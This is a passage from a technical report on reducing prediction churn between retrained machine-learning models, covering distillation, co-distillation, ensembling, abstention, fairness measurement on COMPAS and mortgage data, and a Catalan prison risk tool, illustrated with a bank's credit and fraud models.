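A stress test can reveal only the kind of failure it measures. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call good coverage of possible failures a major challenge. One of their mathematical results suggests that no fixed list of tests could be complete. For a simplified type of neural network, they showed that a small change to the inputs can triple one model's error while barely affecting the error of an equally accurate model. The harmful change is different for each model, so a test that finds a weakness in one version may not find the weakness in the next.

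One response is to search for differences without specifying them in advance. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A language model described how each pair of answers differed. The method then grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives more dangerous advice". The researchers checked these hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

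When one model had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the method found the harmful advice, even though it appeared in only 3.4% of the new comparisons. It also found that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. The method found an undocumented change in style between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with the newer version using tables in 13.9% of answers, up from 0.7%.

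The method missed a model's hidden assumption that the user was a woman because few of the prompts were likely to reveal it, so an open search still depends on the choice of prompts. Kempf and colleagues also compared deliberately changed models, and the differences between models trained with different random seeds may be harder to describe.

Another approach compares the models' internal activity. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) proposes this as a first step in finding "unknown unknowns", to be followed by checks with other methods.

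More simply, the bank can run its ten versions on each month's applications and look for groups of applicants on whom the versions disagree more than they did on past records. This doesn't require repayment data or a guess about what might go wrong, but it can't reveal a weakness that all ten versions share.

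## Keeping predictions stable when a model is replaced

When the bank replaces a model, it can try to keep its predictions stable in two ways. It can train the new model to agree with the current one, whose predictions it knows. Or it can make its training procedure less variable, so that any two models it produces mostly agree, including models the bank hasn't planned yet. A method that works well for one of these may work poorly for the other.

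### Relabelling the training data

Cormier and colleagues keep a new model close to the old one by changing the labels it trains on. The true label y is +1 or −1, and the sign of the old model's score f(x) gives its prediction. The new label is:

αf(x) + (1 − α)y, if the old model was right

εy, if the old model was wrong

The bank would train a model to predict these numbers and use the sign of its output as the decision. The settings α and ε both lie between 0 and 1. α determines how far the label moves towards the old score on cases the old model got right, and ε determines how strongly the new model should correct the old one's mistakes. Suppose both are 0.5 and an applicant repaid, so y is +1. If the old score was 0.2, the new label is 0.6. If the old score was −0.3, the old model was wrong and the new label is 0.5, so the new model still learns the correction, but from a weaker label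 than the original +1.

They tried this on three datasets with three kinds of model. Each new model had 25% more training examples than the old one and three to seven more features. With both settings at 0.5, churn fell by 14% to 46% across the nine cases, with an average of 25%. The new model's accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of that of plain retraining.

Lower churn usually makes an improvement easier to confirm, but in three of the nine cases it became harder to confirm. For random forests on the Twitter data, plain retraining raised accuracy by 0.2 points and relabelling by only 0.1, because relabelling prevented some useful changes along with the useless ones. With 100 labelled examples on which the old and new models disagreed, the chance of confirming the improvement fell from 42% to 16%.

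### Training on the old model's probabilities

Distillation trains one model partly on the outputs of another. Engineers first used it to compress large models into small ones. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, use the old model as the teacher and blend its probabilities with the true label on every case:

target = λ × true label + (1 − λ) × old model's probabilities

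If the old model gave an applicant a 0.7 probability of repayment, the applicant defaulted, and λ is 0.5, then the new model's target for repayment is 0.35.

This looks like a rule of thumb, but it is equivalent to training with an explicit limit on churn. Classifiers usually train by minimising cross-entropy, which for one case is −Σ y log h, where y is the true label, h is the new model's probability and the sum runs over the possible labels. To discourage churn, the bank could add a penalty of μ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities are from the old model's, g. That divergence equals −Σ g log h plus a term the new model can't affect. The quantity to minimise is therefore:

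−Σ y log h − μ Σ g log h = −(1 + μ) Σ [λy + (1 − λ)g] log h, where λ = 1/(1 + μ)

The right-hand side is ordinary training on the blended labels. A stricter limit on churn needs a larger penalty, and so a smaller λ. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues prove that for any limit, some λ yields the most accurate classifier that stays within that limit. That classifier's prediction is λ times the true probability plus (1 − λ) times the old model's. The limit in the proof applies to the average divergence between the two models' probabilities rather than the number of changed decisions. The proof also allows any possible classifier, so a real network only approximates the result. In practice, Jiang and colleagues try values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9 and measure the results.

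### Why distillation beat relabelling

Relabelling uses the old score only when the old model was right, which can bias the new model. Suppose 55% of a group of similar applicants repay, and the old model gives each of them a repayment probability of 0.55. No model could improve on that, so the ideal successor would give the same probability. Distillation does this for any λ, because the targets across the group average 0.55. Relabelling blends in the old score for the 55% who repaid but not for the 45% who defaulted. In the version for probabilities, with α and ε both set to 1, the new model learns a repayment probability of 0.30 and rejects everyone in the group.

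Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues say that this bias remains unless the method ignores the old model entirely or the old model is always certain. By their formula, however, it also disappears whenever α and ε add up to 1, as they did in the 2016 experiments. Something else must contribute to distillation's advantage, probably that it also pulls the new model towards the old one on the old model's mistakes. When Jiang and colleagues gradually replaced the old model's outputs on those mistakes with the true labels, churn at equal accuracy rose steadily on two datasets.

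In their main experiments, they trained a network on 1,000 examples, then trained its successor on those plus 1,000 more. They repeated this 100 times. For each method, they considered only settings at least as accurate as plain retraining and chose the one with the lowest churn. The table shows churn against the old model for six of the 24 datasets they tabulate.

| Dataset | Plain retraining | Starting from the old weights | Relabelling | Distillation |
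|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 6.3% | not accurate enough | 6.6% | 4.4% |
| Bank | 10.0% | 8.4% | 8.8% | 5.6% |
| Electricity | 18.2% | 17.5% | 18.2% | 9.0% |
| Phishing | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18.5% | not accurate enough | 15.8% | 11.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.0% | 47.6% | 45.8% | 29.1% |

Distillation had the lowest churn on all 24 datasets, always at least 20% below plain retraining. Starting from the old model's weights takes the least compute, but on 11 of the datasets the resulting model never became as accurate as one trained from scratch. Several methods meant to stabilise a training procedure also did worse than distillation, so the bank shouldn't assume that they will keep a new model's predictions close to those of a particular old model.

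Distillation's advantage depends on the old model being a decent teacher. On the tabular data and simple image sets, distillation was best in about half of the network and dataset combinations when the old model was trained on only 100 examples, compared with 84% when it was trained on 1,000.

### Updating a language model

Developers who fine-tune a language model for a task have to fine-tune again whenever the base model changes. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) adds a second round of fine-tuning, in which the model learns from both the old and the new fine-tuned versions. For each token in the training text, it learns to match the new version's prediction if its own is already correct, and the old version's prediction otherwise. Only the final model has to run after training. The table gives losses (newly wrong answers) as a share of all test questions.

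| Update and task | Old accuracy | New accuracy | With MUSCLE | Losses without it | Losses with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, language understanding | 72.7% | 72.9% | 79.5% | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, language understanding | 69.8% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, school mathematics | 30.0% | 48.2% | 50.7% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, school mathematics | 3.4% | 30.0% | 27.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

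In the Llama update, losses fell by 41%, partly because the model made fewer mistakes. Losses also fell as a share of its mistakes, from 38% to 30%. In the last row, the old model could solve almost nothing, and learning from it lowered the new model's accuracy by three points without usefully improving stability.

Echterhoff and colleagues argue that a new model should stay consistent even where the old one was wrong, because users learn to work around familiar errors. Bahri and Jiang (2021), in *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn*, argue nearly the opposite, that more churn may be better where the old prediction was wrong. The disagreement matters less for a decision with two labels, because any change to a wrong answer is a correction, and the bank should want it. The case for consistent errors applies where one wrong answer can replace another, as in chatbot replies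 or summaries.

Some developers keep both versions running instead. Sheng and Lu tested sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This helps only if the errors it prevents outnumber the new model's correct answers that it discards. Of the three cases they highlight, one showed a clear gain of 1.8 percentage points on 164 programming problems, which amounts to three problems. They also chose the signal used to flag risky requests after seeing the results.

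Finding the risky requests is the hard part. In one set of multiple-choice questions, among those the old model had got right, the new model's confidence was lower on a question it got wrong than on one it got right 82% to 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In live use, nobody knows in advance which questions the old model would get right, and across all questions the figure fell to between 59% and 63%. Low confidence also picks out questions that both versions get wrong, where using the old model doesn't help. No single signal worked best across tasks and updates.

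An update that adds new classes can shrink the gap between an old class's score and the scores of competing classes. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* describes a way to preserve that gap. In a system that looks up documents, the developer may replace the search component with one that someone else trained. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures how much this worsens results for individual queries and tests whether combining the new component's ranking with that of the old keyword search reduces these losses.

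### Preparing for updates that haven't happened

A bank that doesn't yet know what its next model will look like can simulate updates before launch. Cormier and colleagues imitated an update by taking a random 80% of the training examples and dropping a few features at random. They trained a model on the result, using relabelling to keep it close to the previous model, and repeated this 30 times. Then they trained the version to launch on the full data, again with relabelling, and later trained its successor in the same way. They called this a Markov-chain method because each model depends only on the previous one and a new random draw of data. It cut churn by 28% on average, compared with 25% from relabelling the successor alone, so the 30 simulated updates added little stability.

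The chain is more useful as a test of repeated anchoring. After 30 rounds with α and ε both set to 0.5, accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training, or slightly higher, in nearly every case. In one test with a smaller ε, accuracy dropped sharply once α exceeded 0.8. All the rounds used the same data, so they don't show what would happen if real-world conditions changed between updates.

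More training data reduces churn, but slowly. For some well-behaved methods, Cormier and colleagues prove an upper limit on a smoothed version of churn. The limit shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes four times the data. Neural networks don't have that guarantee. When Prastalo and Jablonka increased one chemistry training set from 200 molecules to 968, churn fell unevenly from 18.2% to 16.1%.

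### Averaging several models

The average of several models' scores varies less between retrainings than any one model's scores, so fewer cases cross the decision threshold. The size of the reduction depends on how the averaged models differ. On their nine chemistry datasets, Prastalo and Jablonka averaged five networks, each trained on a different bootstrap resample (bagging). This cut churn between retrainings by 40% to 54% on every dataset with no loss of accuracy. Averaging five networks that shared one resample and differed only in their seeds barely changed churn on eight of the nine. Averaging the weights from different stages of one training run, or averaging predictions made with random dropout, didn't help consistently either.

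These networks were small and were trained on between 304 and 4,658 examples, so the choice of examples caused most of the variation. For the image classifiers described earlier in this report, new seeds alone produced nearly as much disagreement as new data, so averaging over seeds should remove much more of the disagreement than it does for these small networks.

Running five models for every prediction takes five times as much compute as running one. Prastalo and Jablonka also propose a method that needs less, twin-bootstrap, which trains two networks on different resamples, penalises differences between their predictions and averages the two. It cut churn by a median of 65%, lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points, and beat an average of two ordinary bagged networks on seven of eight held-out datasets and tied on the other. The strength of the penalty has to be chosen carefully,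 because the value that suited small networks lowered a pre-trained image network's accuracy by 26 points. A penalty 30 times weaker avoided the damage. Their rule for choosing the strength allows accuracy on a development dataset to fall by two points, which is probably too much for a bank.

### Training copies that learn from each other

Co-distillation gives developers much of the benefit of averaging without having to run several models to make predictions. The developer trains two copies of a model at once, starting from different random weights. After a warm-up period, each copy's loss includes a term for how far its predictions are from the other's. When training ends, the developer keeps only one copy.

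Anil, Pereyra and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Distributed Neural Network Training Through Online Distillation*, tested co-distillation on 43 million records of whether people clicked on advertisements, published by the company Criteo. When they retrained an ordinary network, its click probabilities changed by 0.029 on average. The change was 0.022 for averages of two networks and 0.019 for co-distilled networks, about 35% less than for ordinary retraining, with no extra computation per prediction. Co-distillation also gave slightly lower prediction loss. They ran each experiment only five times, so its small advantage over averaging may be due to chance, and the figures measure changes in probabilities, not in decisions.

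Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured changed labels on five image datasets. They used co-distillation with a symmetric penalty between the two copies, and also tried confidence sharpening. A model's confidence gap is the distance between its top two probabilities, and two models can give different labels only if their probabilities differ by more than the smaller of their gaps. Co-distillation shrinks the differences between the models' probabilities, while sharpening widens the gaps by penalising predictions that spread probability over several labels. The table shows churn between independent runs, and the headings give how much training each method needs relative to one ordinary model.

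| Dataset | Ordinary (1×) | Sharpening (1×) | Co-distillation (2×) | Both (2×) | Average of two, distilled into one (3×) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 5.6% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.8% | 26.6% | 17.7% | 17.1% | 18.9% |
| ImageNet | 15.2% | 14.9% | 11.5% | 11.1% | 12.9% |
| iNaturalist (species) | 27.0% | 25.8% | 21.7% | 21.0% | 25.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 14.3% | 14.1% | 8.5% | 7.8% | 9.8% |

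Co-distillation reduced churn by 20% to 41% and raised accuracy on every dataset. Sharpening on its own barely reduced churn and made the probabilities less trustworthy. On ImageNet, it raised the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy from 3.7 to 6.2 points. With co-distillation, the gap was 2.4 points. A lender that prices loans by risk should avoid sharpening, because it would make the risk estimates worse and barely improve stability.

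### Smoothing the labels

A single training label can be misleading, and networks that try to fit such labels exactly may do so in different ways. Ordinary label smoothing moves every label a little towards an even split. Bahri and Jiang adapt the amount to each case by looking at similar cases. They train a preliminary model, use its outputs to find the *k* training examples most similar to each case, and average those examples' labels. They then train the final model on:

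new label = (1 − a) × true label + a × [b × even split + (1 − b) × neighbours' average]

Suppose an applicant defaulted but seven of the ten most similar applicants repaid. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.5, the target probability of repayment is 0.8 × (0.25 + 0.35), or 0.48, instead of 0. This reduces the influence of one unlucky default on the model.

This method cut churn by 24% to 54% across six tasks and usually improved accuracy. On images of house numbers, churn fell from 14.6% to 11.0%. A simpler method called mixup did better on that dataset, at 9.6%, and on Fashion-MNIST. Mixup trains the model on random blends of two examples and their labels, and it needs no preliminary model.

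Rankings of these methods are unreliable. Bahri and Jiang found that co-distillation reduced churn on the house numbers by only 15%, while Bhojanapalli and colleagues found a 34% reduction with the same type of penalty, dataset and network design. Different training settings probably explain the gap, so the bank should test two or three methods on its own data before choosing one.

### What stability costs

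A model that learns from its predecessor also learns some of its mistakes. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that their method could pass on the old model's biases, but they didn't test whether it does. The bank has no repayment records for applicants it refused, so it may not notice that a new model has learned from the old one to refuse good borrowers.

Anchoring also slows corrections. Suppose 20% of a certain kind of card payment used to be fraudulent, and a new scam has raised that to 70%. The old model scores these payments at 0.2, and the bank blocks payments that score above 0.5. If each month's model reaches the ideal blend that distillation aims for, the gap between the score and the true fraud rate shrinks from 0.5 to 0.5(1 − λ)ⁿ after *n* months.

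| λ | Score after one month | Months until the bank blocks the scam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no anchoring) | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 9 |

This assumes that each month's training data fully reflects the new scam. If the bank trains on a year of records, the delay will be longer.

Distilling each new model from the previous one also makes the models harder to maintain. Anil and colleagues point out that reproducing the latest model requires every teacher before it and everything needed to train each one. If the bank discovers that March's data was corrupt, it may have to rebuild every model since March. Co-distillation avoids this because both copies train together from the start. However, it requires more computation, because the bank trains two models to use one, and comparing the copies can add nearly 50% to the computation in each step.

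### Agreement with an arbitrary model

Agreement between successive models doesn't make their decisions less arbitrary. Watson-Daniels and colleagues analyse churn using the set of near-best models, and show that the old model is only one of many that the bank could equally well have used. Suppose 40% of training runs would refuse a certain applicant, who applies every month for a year. If the bank retrains from scratch each month and the runs are independent, it will refuse the applicant about five times on average. If every new model copies the first one perfectly, there is a 40% chance that the bank will refuse all twelve applications and a 60% chance that it will refuse none. Copying eliminates churn, but it lets the first model's random seed decide the outcome for the whole year.

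The bank can measure this by starting two lines of models from different seeds and anchoring each new model to the previous one in its line. Successive models within a line might disagree on 1% of applicants while the two lines disagree on 10%. Averaging and co-distillation do reduce disagreement between independent lines, so decisions depend less on the randomness of one training run. The bank's other choices, such as the type of model and the features, remain as open to dispute as before.

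### Choosing a method for a model retrained every month

Suppose the bank retrains its card-fraud model every month. The model has to score each payment in a fraction of a second, and staff learn the true outcomes within weeks. Plain retraining changes 6% of decisions each month.

The bank should first find out where that 6% comes from. It retrains several times on one month's data with new seeds, and the runs disagree on 5% of payments, so most of the monthly churn has little to do with new kinds of fraud. It also retrains on bootstrap resamples, which adds hardly any disagreement because the bank has millions of records. Co-distillation suits the bank because it reduces the variation between seeds and leaves only one model to run. If the bank had only a few thousand records, resampling would probably add much more disagreement, and averaging five bagged models would be better, provided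 the bank could run all five. The bank rules out confidence sharpening because its investigators use the scores to decide which payments to check first.

Next, the bank tests whether to also anchor the new model to last month's. It trains both co-distilled copies on labels blended with the probabilities last month's model predicted. The studies above tested these methods separately, so the bank has to measure the combination. The table shows invented but plausible results on 10,000 recent payments, of which last month's model got 9,000 right.

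| Candidate | Correct | Old mistakes corrected | New mistakes | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retraining | 9,040 | 320 | 280 | 6.0% |
| Co-distillation | 9,060 | 230 | 170 | 4.0% |
| Co-distillation, λ = 0.7 | 9,060 | 180 | 120 | 3.0% |
| Co-distillation, λ = 0.3 | 9,020 | 60 | 40 | 1.0% |

The bank can use the same rule as Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues and choose the candidate with the lowest churn among those at least as accurate as plain retraining. That candidate is co-distillation with λ at 0.7. The last candidate has a third of the churn, but it corrects only 60 of the old model's 1,000 mistakes and would take three months to start blocking the scam in the earlier example.

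Before launch, the bank should separately compare the candidates on each recent type of fraud, because an average over all payments can hide a slow response to a new scam. If investigators have identified a new scam, the bank can train on the true labels alone for those payments and keep the blend for the rest. Every few months, the bank should train a co-distilled model with no anchor. If that model is clearly more accurate on recent payments, the bank should launch it, accept the churn and start the next chain from it.

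## Deciding the cases on which models disagree

Averaging and co-distillation reduce the number of disputed cases, but some always remain, and the bank needs a rule for deciding them. Suppose it trains 101 versions of its credit model on bootstrap resamples, and about 70% of them refuse a certain applicant. If the pool is calibrated in the sense defined earlier, about 70% of applicants with that split will default. The table shows the decision on this applicant under each of five rules.

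| Rule | Outcome | Chance that the decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Refusal | 30% |
| Abstention | A loan officer decides | Depends on the officer |
| Random draw of one model | 70% chance of refusal | 42% |
| Reconciliation | Depends on how similar past applicants turned out | Depends on the corrections |
| Decision in the person's favour | Approval | 70% |

The bank can't choose a rule by accuracy alone. The last rule is the most likely to be wrong, but its mistakes harm the bank, while a wrong refusal harms an applicant who would have repaid.

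### Voting and drawing at random

A random draw is wrong more often than a vote because it sometimes picks a model from the minority. The 42% in the table comes from the earlier formula for the error of a calibrated run, 2*q*(1 − *q*). Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, compared both approaches with averaging the models' probabilities, using pools of 25 models on four datasets. Picking a model at random for each case gave accuracy 1% to 4% lower, in relative terms, than averaging. The accuracy of majority voting was within 1% of that of averaging.

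Voting also makes decisions easier to reproduce. If 55% of all possible versions would refuse an applicant, a vote of 101 versions will refuse about 84% of the time. If 70% would refuse, the vote will almost always refuse.

A method by Black, Leino and Fredrikson abstains only when it can't tell which label most models would predict. Cooper and colleagues object that a majority can be small even when it is reproducible. With enough models, the bank can be sure that 55% of versions would refuse the applicant, but the other 45% would still approve.

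Singh and Castillo reject both rules for decisions about prisoners. A combination of many models is harder to explain than a single one, and they cite evidence that people affected by decisions often dislike randomization. The next section covers moral arguments for lotteries. A bank that drew at random would have to draw only once per applicant. Otherwise, someone with a 30% chance of approval could apply three times and have a 66% chance of getting the loan.

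### Abstaining when the vote is close

Cooper and colleagues' algorithm makes a prediction only when the models agree strongly enough:

1. Train 101 models, each on its own bootstrap resample.
2. Calculate the applicant's self-consistency, the share of pairs of models that agree.
3. If it reaches a chosen threshold, return the majority's prediction. The experiments use 0.75, which takes at least 87 of the 101 votes.
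4. Otherwise, make no prediction and leave the decision to some other process.

In the simple ensembling variant, each vote comes from one ordinary model. In super ensembling, each vote is the majority vote of a bagged group of models, often 51 of them. These groups disagree with each other less than single models do, so super ensembling abstains less often.

Suppose 60% of ordinary models would refuse an applicant. Self-consistency is 0.52, so simple ensembling abstains. If the votes within a group were independent, a group of 51 models would refuse about 93% of the time. Self-consistency between groups would then be 0.87, and super ensembling would refuse the applicant, even though 40% of ordinary models would approve. The real effect is smaller because the models in a group share a resample. Super ensembling therefore relies, within each group, on the thin majorities that Cooper and colleagues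 criticise.

They tested both variants with random forests on the Old Adult income data:

| | Single forests | Simple | Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error among people who got a prediction | 17% | 8% | 14% |
| Women without a prediction | 0% | 11.2% | 2.0% |
| Men without a prediction | 0% | 28.4% | 5.4% |

Simple ensembling abstained on people whose outcomes the models could barely predict. The error rate among them was close to 40%, not much better than tossing a coin.

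Most of the fall in the error rate from 17% to 8% comes from leaving out the hardest cases. The published rates imply that simple ensembling abstained on about 23% of people. Out of 10,000 people, it would decide 7,700 and get about 600 wrong. Of the 2,300 it left out, about 900 would have received a wrong prediction. Counting both groups, the error rate is about 15%, which is close to the original 17%.

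Whether abstention helps overall depends on how accurately people decide the abstained cases. If loan officers got 25% of those 2,300 cases wrong, total error would be about 12%. If they got 40% wrong, it would stay at about 15%, and the bank would have paid for 2,300 reviews. Cooper and colleagues didn't test human review. Singh and Castillo cite mixed evidence from criminal justice. Recidivism assessments are most accurate when trained professionals follow a structured process and can overrule the model, but both experts and laypeople tend to overestimate the risk.

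The number of reviews also depends heavily on the type of model. These are the results for women in a Taiwanese dataset on credit card default (men's figures were up to about four points higher):

| Model | Error of a single model | Simple: abstentions | Simple: error | Super: abstentions | Super: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 17.8% | 2.1% | 17.0% | 0.4% | 17.5% |
| Random forest | 20.5% | 24.0% | 12.0% | 3.9% | 15.8% |
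| Decision tree | 26.8% | 56.7% | 9.6% | 6.7% | 15.3% |

A bank that used logistic regression would almost never abstain, although its model would be wrong about one woman in six. Abstention based on disagreement can't catch mistakes that all the models share.

Despite their low error rates, the other models also pose a problem for a lender because they can miss many defaulters. After simple ensembling, the decision trees identified only about 21% of the defaulters among the women whose cases they decided, compared with 41% for a single tree on all women. The ensembled trees predicted that most of the women whose cases they decided would repay.

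### Whether abstention makes predictions fair

Cooper and colleagues claim that most standard benchmarks for fairness research are close to fair once they account for arbitrariness, even without any method designed to make them fair. They compare error rates between groups, such as white and non-white defendants, and usually find gaps of only a few percentage points. They name Old Adult as one of two exceptions.

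After abstention, however, these comparisons cover only the people who received a prediction. On COMPAS, simple ensembling with random forests abstained on 54% of defendants, so the results describe fewer than half of them. On German Credit, decision trees abstained on 65% of both men and women. The two groups' error rates were almost equal, but the trees predicted good credit for 97.7% of the men and 99.6% of the women they classified.

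Measuring error only on the people a system makes decisions about can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose a system gets 5% of its decisions wrong in each of two groups, but abstains on 10% of one group and 30% of the other. If reviewers decide the remaining cases and get 30% of them wrong, the final error is 7.5% in the first group and 12.5% in the second. Cooper and colleagues argue that unequal abstention may be better than giving one group more arbitrary predictions, and they found that such inequality was uncommon. But on mortgage data from New York, simple ensembling with random forests abstained on 35.6% of non-white applicants and 29.3% of white ones.

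The same omission explains why the paper's two figures for the gap in self-consistency between men and women on Old Adult differ. The larger figure covers everyone, while the smaller gives no weight to scores below 0.75, so abstention reduces it by construction.

A more serious problem is that the error rates Cooper and colleagues report don't match their definition. They define a false negative rate as the share of people with the positive outcome whom the model misses, but in their results the false positive and false negative rates add up to the total error rate, so each is a share of the whole group. When two groups reoffend at different rates, using the whole group as the denominator can make very different treatment look similar.

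The published figures are enough to work out the rates as the paper defines them. Single forests predicted that 35.0% of white defendants would reoffend. Of all white defendants, they wrongly predicted reoffending for 16.0% and missed 19.9% who did reoffend. The share who reoffended was therefore 35.0 − 16.0 + 19.9, or 38.9%, and the forests missed 19.9 ÷ 38.9, or 51%, of those reoffenders. The table gives all the COMPAS rates calculated this way.

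| | Non-white | White | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged, single forests | 35% | 26% | 9 |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged, simple ensembling | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| Reoffenders missed, single forests | 39% | 51% | 12 |
| Reoffenders missed, simple ensembling | 27% | 54% | 27 |

By the usual definitions, COMPAS was not close to fair before abstention, and one of the gaps more than doubled afterwards. On the New York mortgage data, the paper reports a gap of 0.0 points between the false positive rates of white and non-white applicants after simple ensembling. The properly calculated rates are about 39% for white applicants and 26% for non-white applicants, where a false positive means the system approved someone whom lenders had refused.

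Part of the paper's argument still holds, because comparing total error doesn't depend on the definition of a false positive. On COMPAS, the total error of single forests was similar for both groups, averaging 36.9% and 35.9%. But individual forests varied widely. One had an error rate 9 points higher for non-white defendants, while another had one 7 points higher for white defendants. Some of that variation is due to chance in the choice of test cases, but a researcher who tested only one forest could have concluded that either group had the higher error rate. The bank should therefore measure fairness over many models and include the final decisions on the people it sent to review.

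### Correcting the models until they agree

The bank can look for evidence about which models are wrong instead of choosing between their conflicting predictions. Haghighat and colleagues propose three ways to do this, each using a validation set of cases with known outcomes.

**Outlier correction** changes the labels of cases whose recorded outcome strongly contradicts the average prediction. In the training set, it reverses the label, and the bank can then retrain the models. In the validation set, it replaces the label with the average prediction. This removes recording errors, but it can also replace correct labels with wrong ones. For example, a borrower who repaid when nearly every model predicted a default would enter the new training data as a defaulter, which would reinforce any mistake that the models share.

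**Local patching** corrects one model at a time. For each new applicant, it finds the most similar validation cases and subtracts the model's predictions from the actual outcomes. If a large enough share of these differences have the same sign, it shifts the applicant's score by the average of the differences with that sign. It cancels the shift if applying it to those similar cases would increase the model's squared error on them.

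Suppose a model gave five similar applicants repayment probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, and all but the last repaid. The differences between outcome (1 for repaid, 0 for defaulted) and prediction are 0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and −0.6. The four positive differences average 0.4, so the method tests adding 0.4 to the new applicant's score. With scores capped at 1, this shift reduces the average squared error on the five cases from 0.204 to 0.202, so the method keeps it. An applicant with a score of 0.55 would rise to 0.95 on the evidence of five people, one of whom defaulted. Averaging all five differences would have given a shift of 0.2 and a lower error of 0.164.

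Haghighat and colleagues used five similar cases in their experiments and suggest that this was too few, which could explain why patching alone reduced accuracy. Judging from the example, another cause may be that the shift does not take into account the differences with the opposite sign.

**Pairwise reconciliation** builds on work by Roth and colleagues, who pointed out that if two models differ substantially over a group of cases, at least one must be wrong about the group, and outcomes can show which. The method works as follows:

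1. Find the pairs of models whose probabilities differ most on the validation set.
2. For each pair, collect the cases on which one model's probability is clearly higher than the other's. Do the same for the opposite direction, and keep the larger collection.
3. Identify the model with the larger squared error on those cases.
4. Shift that model's predictions towards a blend of the actual outcomes and the whole pool's original average.
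5. Keep the shift only if it reduces the model's error by a set amount. If it does, apply it to new cases on which the two models differ in the same direction.
6. Repeat until the models nearly agree or no shift passes the test.

For example, suppose models A and B give a group of applicants average repayment probabilities of 0.70 and 0.40. Half the group repaid, so A had the larger error, and the pool's average was 0.54. With equal weight on outcomes and the pool, A's predictions change by 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.70) + 0.5 × (0.54 − 0.70) = −0.18, which lowers their average to 0.52.

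The table shows relative changes compared with averaging the 25 original models. Disagreement here is the share of cases on which two models' probabilities differ by more than 0.05, averaged over all pairs. The last two datasets come from US census records.

| Dataset | Patching: disagreement | Patching: accuracy | Pairwise: disagreement | Pairwise: accuracy | All three: disagreement | All three: accuracy |
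|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | −40% | −0.5% | −99.7% | +0.3% | −98.8% | +0.3% |
| COMPAS | −19% | −1.8% | −99.8% | −0.7% | −99.0% | −0.7% |
| Folk Mobility | −21% | −0.8% | −90.5% | +1.0% | −87.7% | +0.9% |
| Folk Travel | −22% | −4.2% | −96.1% | +2.6% | −95.6% | +2.4% |

Pairwise reconciliation nearly eliminated disagreement and improved accuracy on three of the four datasets. The gains in accuracy, though small, are better evidence than the reduction in disagreement that the corrections helped, because replacing all 25 predictions with their average would eliminate disagreement completely.

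Haghighat and colleagues recommend combining patching with pairwise reconciliation because patching brought predictions closer to the outcomes of similar people. But they measured closeness by absolute error, which overconfidence can reduce. If 80% of similar applicants repaid, a prediction of 0.8 has an average absolute error of 0.32, while a prediction of 1 has an error of 0.20. Majority voting, which pushes scores towards 0 and 1, had lower absolute error than patching on all four datasets.

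They also measured agreement only within each corrected pool. A refused applicant would want to know whether a second pool, trained and reconciled separately, would reach the same decision. The bank could test this by building two such pools and calculating the churn between their final predictions.

### A prison risk tool with 78 alternatives

Prisons in Catalonia have used the risk assessment tool RisCanvi since 2009. It combines 43 facts about a prisoner, such as age at first offence and level of education, to rate their risk as low, medium or high. Prison staff use the result in their evaluations, which judges consider when deciding on parole.

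Singh and Castillo studied what would happen if equally good models replaced it. They assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019 and wrote a program that applied the legal definition of recidivism, which is returning to prison within five years to serve a sentence for a new crime. They trained their models on releases before 2019 and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019, 29% of whom reoffended by this definition.

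Their basic model is a scoring system that adds up whole-number points and compares the total with a threshold. From ten versions of it, each found with a different seed, they searched for other scoring systems whose balanced error (the average of the false positive and false negative rates) was at most 1 percentage point higher. Among these, they looked for the smallest gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality, and kept every model that came close to the smallest gap. This gave a combined pool of 78 models. (The paper also gives an average of 3.9 models per seed, which would make 39, so the size of the pool is uncertain.)

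On average, two models from the pool agreed on 91% of people, and all the models in the pool agreed on nearly 70%. The remaining 30% or so were roughly 560 people. On these people, two models disagreed about 30% of the time, as they would if about 64 models made one prediction and 14 made the other. Most of these people had scores close to the threshold.

The models agreed this often even though they gave very different numbers of points to the same facts. Singh and Castillo attribute this to the models making mostly the same mistakes, which may result from the requirements for entering the pool. No model could lower someone's risk score for an unfavourable fact, such as drug abuse, and every model had to have small gaps between groups. Earlier studies that found more conflict had usually required only low error. The extra requirements are a plausible explanation, since each one excludes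 some models that might have disagreed, but Singh and Castillo didn't build a pool without them for comparison.

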